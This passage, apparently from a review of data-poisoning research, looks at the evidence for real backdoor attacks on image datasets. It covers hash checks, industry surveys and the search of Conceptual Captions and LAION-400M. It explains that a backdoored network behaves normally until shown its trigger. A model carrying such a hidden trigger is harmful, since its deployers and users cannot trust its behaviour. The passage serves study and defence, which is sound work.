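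Hash checks also reject pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures originally in the Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, so a strict check would have thrown away the other 1.8 million. Hash checks also can't detect poisoning that was already in a picture when the maintainers first collected it.

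### What companies fear and what has happened

Company surveys show concern about poisoning, which is not evidence that attacks have occurred. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 28 organisations feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. The questionnaire in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) has separate questions on whether respondents consider particular threats relevant to their work and whether anyone has already circumvented their AI systems.

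In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about access to their data. About 72% said outsiders had no access to the training data, and 7% said it was public. Data can still be exposed at its source, but 30% used no public data and another 20% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. By contrast, 20 of the 32 backdoor papers in an earlier survey assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training set.

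The share of public data is only an upper limit on what an outsider could change. The respondents also worked on many kinds of AI, not just image classifiers. Almost half adapted models made by somebody else, which an attacker could tamper with even if the respondents controlled their own data. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) likewise lists unrealistic assumptions about the attacker among the field's main problems.

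Grosse and colleagues mention earlier research that reported real-world poisoning, but they give no details of the systems involved. None of these studies documents the poisoning of a deployed image classifier. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. To look for one, they searched Conceptual Captions for websites that had changed both owner and pictures. The one clear match belonged to a speculator who served advertisements. They also found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, although about 180 million of its pictures had changed and they could inspect only a sample of the websites.

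That search covered one route into two datasets. Elsewhere, a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because a backdoored network behaves normally until someone shows it the trigger. Even then, the owner may mistake the result for an ordinary error. A company that discovers an attack may also prefer not to publicise it.

Public records would miss attacks that nobody notices. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers (*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025). Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) add in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that AI security incident reporting still lacks practical standards.

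Attackers may also have had little reason to try poisoning. Grosse and colleagues cite work suggesting that real attacks on AI systems don't need to be as complex as academic ones. If an easier method works, an attacker doesn't need to poison a training set and wait for someone to train a model on it.
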